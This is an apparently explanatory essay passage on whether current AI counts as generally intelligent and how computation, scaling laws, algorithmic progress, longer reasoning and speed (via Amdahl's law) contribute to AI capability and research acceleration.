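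A fairer comparison could give people and models the same two jobs every six months, such as fixing a bug in a program and choosing which new feature to build. Experts would judge the choice without knowing whether a person or a model made it. If models outperformed a growing share of people at fixing bugs but not at choosing features, the gap between their abilities at the two jobs would be widening in a meaningful sense.

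### Does current AI count as general?

People who agree on these results can still disagree about whether AI has general intelligence, because they define it differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current AI is generally intelligent because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks against several definitions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a human-style profile of abilities or on efficient learning did not, and economic definitions needed evidence that AI had replaced workers. He did all the scoring himself, so other researchers might reach different verdicts.

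*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, knowledge, vision, long-term memory and speed, each counting for up to 10% of the total score. A system that was extremely fast but could do nothing else would therefore score at most 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

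The best argument for this approach is that it exposes weaknesses that other strengths could hide. GPT-5 had broad knowledge but almost no ability to store new long-term memories, and better mathematics would not have filled that gap. A critic can reply that the equal weights are arbitrary, since someone who scored 90% but could never remember a new colleague's name or yesterday's work would struggle in most jobs. The result also depends on whether the test allows software that stores notes for the model.

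Chollet's objection to judging machines by skill also applies to tests borrowed from psychology. A high vocabulary score is weaker evidence of learning ability in a model than in a person, because a developer can train the model on vocabulary directly.

In their *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that general intelligence in people doesn't require perfection or knowledge of every field. A chemistry professor who can't read music is still generally intelligent. We judge other people by what they can do across many subjects, and on this view we should judge AI the same way.

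The new mathematical proofs and the near-perfect scores on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection that a model's range may reflect the range of its training, since a model can't succeed at either by recalling stored answers. But a professor can spend six months learning to read music and still remember it the following year, whereas most current models need notes or further training to keep what they learn. Whether this matters depends on whether "general intelligence" means performing well in many domains or being able to master new ones over time.

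In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people are good at the problems their brains evolved and learned to handle, and they don't notice the countless problems they can't imagine.

LeCun supported this with a calculation much like the one for the box of switches. The optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no rules for responding to them. A brain with 10^14 connections, each storing 32 bits, could represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) rules. The exponent for the possible rules, 2^1,000,000, has more than 300,000 digits, while the exponent for the rules a brain could represent has 16, so a brain can represent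 only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, but brains are still extremely general. Almost all the rules in LeCun's calculation have no usable pattern, so failing to represent them is hardly a weakness. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

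Hassabis also argued that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any calculation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

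## What computation contributes to general ability

Some of the largest computations ever run produced the AI systems with the broadest abilities, which makes it harder to dismiss computation as mere calculation. Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for the importance of computation in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

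His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. On a fixed machine, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But a few years later much more computation is available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

Sutton recalls that most computer-chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov using deep search on special hardware. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He argues that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

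Language models have since given this argument much more support. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics, on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Each generation was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI did not write a separate program for law or physics. If Sutton is right, general ability may simply be what a good learning method produces with enough computation.

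Sutton's argument concerns the total number of operations, and calculation speed matters because it makes a large total practical. The result also depends on what those operations are applied to. AlphaZero's training used an enormous amount of computation, but each copy trained on only one game and learned only that game.

### From operations to breadth

Training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for every token of text:

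total operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 operations. With more computation, a developer can use more text, a larger model or both. More text is usually more varied, and a model needs different knowledge to predict the next word of a court judgment, a chemistry paper or a recipe. A larger model can store more of this knowledge and more of the features that several subjects share.

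In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the benefit of each in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

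Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants didn't fit it. They reported new ones in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

The corrected constants imply a ratio of about 20 tokens per weight at the scale of DeepMind's model Chinchilla, the same ratio DeepMind had used. The constants describe one kind of network and one collection of text, so they don't apply directly to current models. But according to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), formulas of this kind helped companies decide to spend millions of dollars on a training run, because the formulas let them predict roughly how good the result would be.

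Suppose a developer has only a billion tokens, or roughly 7,500 books. With the corrected constants, the data term is 2,085 ÷ (10^9)^0.37, or about 1.06 using the unrounded exponent. (The original constants give 1.24.) This term does not depend on the number of weights, so making the model larger does not reduce it.

| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
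|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 billion | 6 × 10^17 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 3.68 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 3.24 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 2.91 |
| Unlimited | 1 billion | Unlimited | 0 | 1.06 | 2.88 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 2.26 |

Training a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens takes as much computation as training one with a billion weights on a trillion tokens. By the formula, the larger model's uncertainty would be equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens, and the smaller model's to a choice among fewer than ten.

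The formula probably overestimates the larger model's performance. Nobody fitted it to cases that pair such a large model with so little text, and a huge network would probably memorise the text. More computation can get somewhat more out of a small collection, because a model can train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit faded.

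### More computation or better methods?

Developers usually call this first stage of training *pretraining* and follow it with reinforcement learning. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models. OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed sample of its own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents the published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

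| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so the comparison shows only that capability depends on more than pretraining.

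According to company figures released by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the figure covers only most of the models. Kaplan also wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

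Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly methods improve. They put models on a single capability scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and used this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size gave an average k of 0.168. Everything else that improves a model, including better data, goes into b, which rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. To gain that much from computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as many operations. So each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a sixth.

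The same k implies that a developer who kept GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times as much computation to reach GPT-5's score. These figures are very uncertain, because k comes from only three families of four models each. Depending on the family, the yearly gain could be from nothing to 50-fold.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply a gain of roughly three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold by tracking only the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

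The gains look much more modest at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold over six years, which means efficiency less than doubled each year.

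One reason may be that the best methods need a lot of computation to show their value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Their further experiments suggest that much of the remainder comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with an invented example in which a new design saves only about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

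This partly reconciles Kaplan with Sutton. If a method is better because it makes good use of a large computation, its success supports both views, and the credit can't be split into exact percentages for the method and the computation. Patel and Han similarly think that better designs mattered in their own result mainly because they made larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping the calculations stable.

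Kaplan also ranks computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The 10^26 figure for a single model leaves out the experiments that preceded that model. The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

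Sutton's argument is strongest against researchers who write their own knowledge of a subject into a program. It does not imply that every general method is practical. Levin search is as general as a method can be, yet it could take 40,000 years to find a 100-bit program. Inventing the transformer and choosing what to train it on also required human knowledge, though about learning rather than about law or chess.

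### Reasoning for longer

A trained model can also use more computation while it answers. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two operations per weight, however hard the token is to predict. It can do more calculation on a problem by writing out intermediate steps, because each step adds tokens. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. The written steps also serve as working memory. For a model with 100 billion weights, an answer of 100 tokens takes about 2 × 10^13 operations, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 times as many.

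Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, but the timing alone can't separate their effects. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) also thinks longer reasoning probably accelerated progress. He notes that some models improve with extra computation only up to the amount they used per task in training, while some newer ones keep improving well beyond it.

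Longer reasoning helps most when someone can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts. With a reliable checker, it has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of solving the problem within 20 attempts. Without one, the model has to choose among its own answers. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, picking the most common answer will nearly always be a mistake, and more attempts make that mistake more likely.

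Checkable answers are also useful in training, which helps explain AI's recent progress in mathematics. But no amount of reasoning can replace a missing observation. Even the scientists in "That Alien Message" needed part of a second picture to choose between their theories.

The computation available for reasoning depends on more than chips' advertised speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chip that calculates quickly may still spend much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

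### What speed adds to a general mind

Computation has been a way to produce general ability, but speed has a different value for a system that already has general ability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Most people would expect the dog to gain a lot of experience but no human insight. This is an intuition rather than an experimental result, but it fits the chess programs, which can't learn shogi however fast they run.

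A faster human mind could do much more than a faster dog mind, because extra speed would not give a dog the ability to learn what people can. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster, and a *quality superintelligence* as one that is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. He imagines a human mind running 10,000 times faster than normal, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It could become an expert in one field after another, because a person can already learn any of them with enough time.

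Bostrom also argues that either kind could eventually produce the other. A team of very fast researchers might work out how to build a smarter mind, even if none of them was smarter than a person. But they would have to test their ideas, and the tests might not run 10,000 times faster.

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

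overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent on work that does not speed up, and s is the speed-up of the rest. If a fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times faster. The table shows the same project, assuming it originally takes 100 days.

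| Change | Thinking | Waiting for experiments | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 8 days | 20 days | 28 days | 3.6 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.8 days | 20 days | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 days | 20 days | 20 days | 5 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half the waiting | 0.8 days | 10 days | 10.8 days | 9.3 |
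| Thinking 100 times faster, a tenth of the waiting | 0.8 days | 2 days | 2.8 days | 36 |

The limit of five assumes that the researchers need the same experiments however well they think. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, as it did with the switches, where ten chosen tests were more useful than 100 random observations. A fast thinker could simulate experiments while it waits and run only the most informative ones, if it understands the subject well enough to simulate it. It could also run several experiments at once. But a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years.

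AI research is an unusual case because most of its experiments are computations. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. In this model, a hundredfold increase in research labour with the same computation would speed up progress about 13-fold. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula sets no upper limit on the speedup from extra labour, because it assumes that more labour can always make somewhat better use of the same machines. Nobody has tested that assumption anywhere near a hundredfold increase.

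Even when work speeds up by a smaller amount, progress speeds up less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI at one stage made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is only one part of the work.

The effect has probably grown since then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computation for their experiments, and that METR credits AI with some of what the extra experiments achieved.
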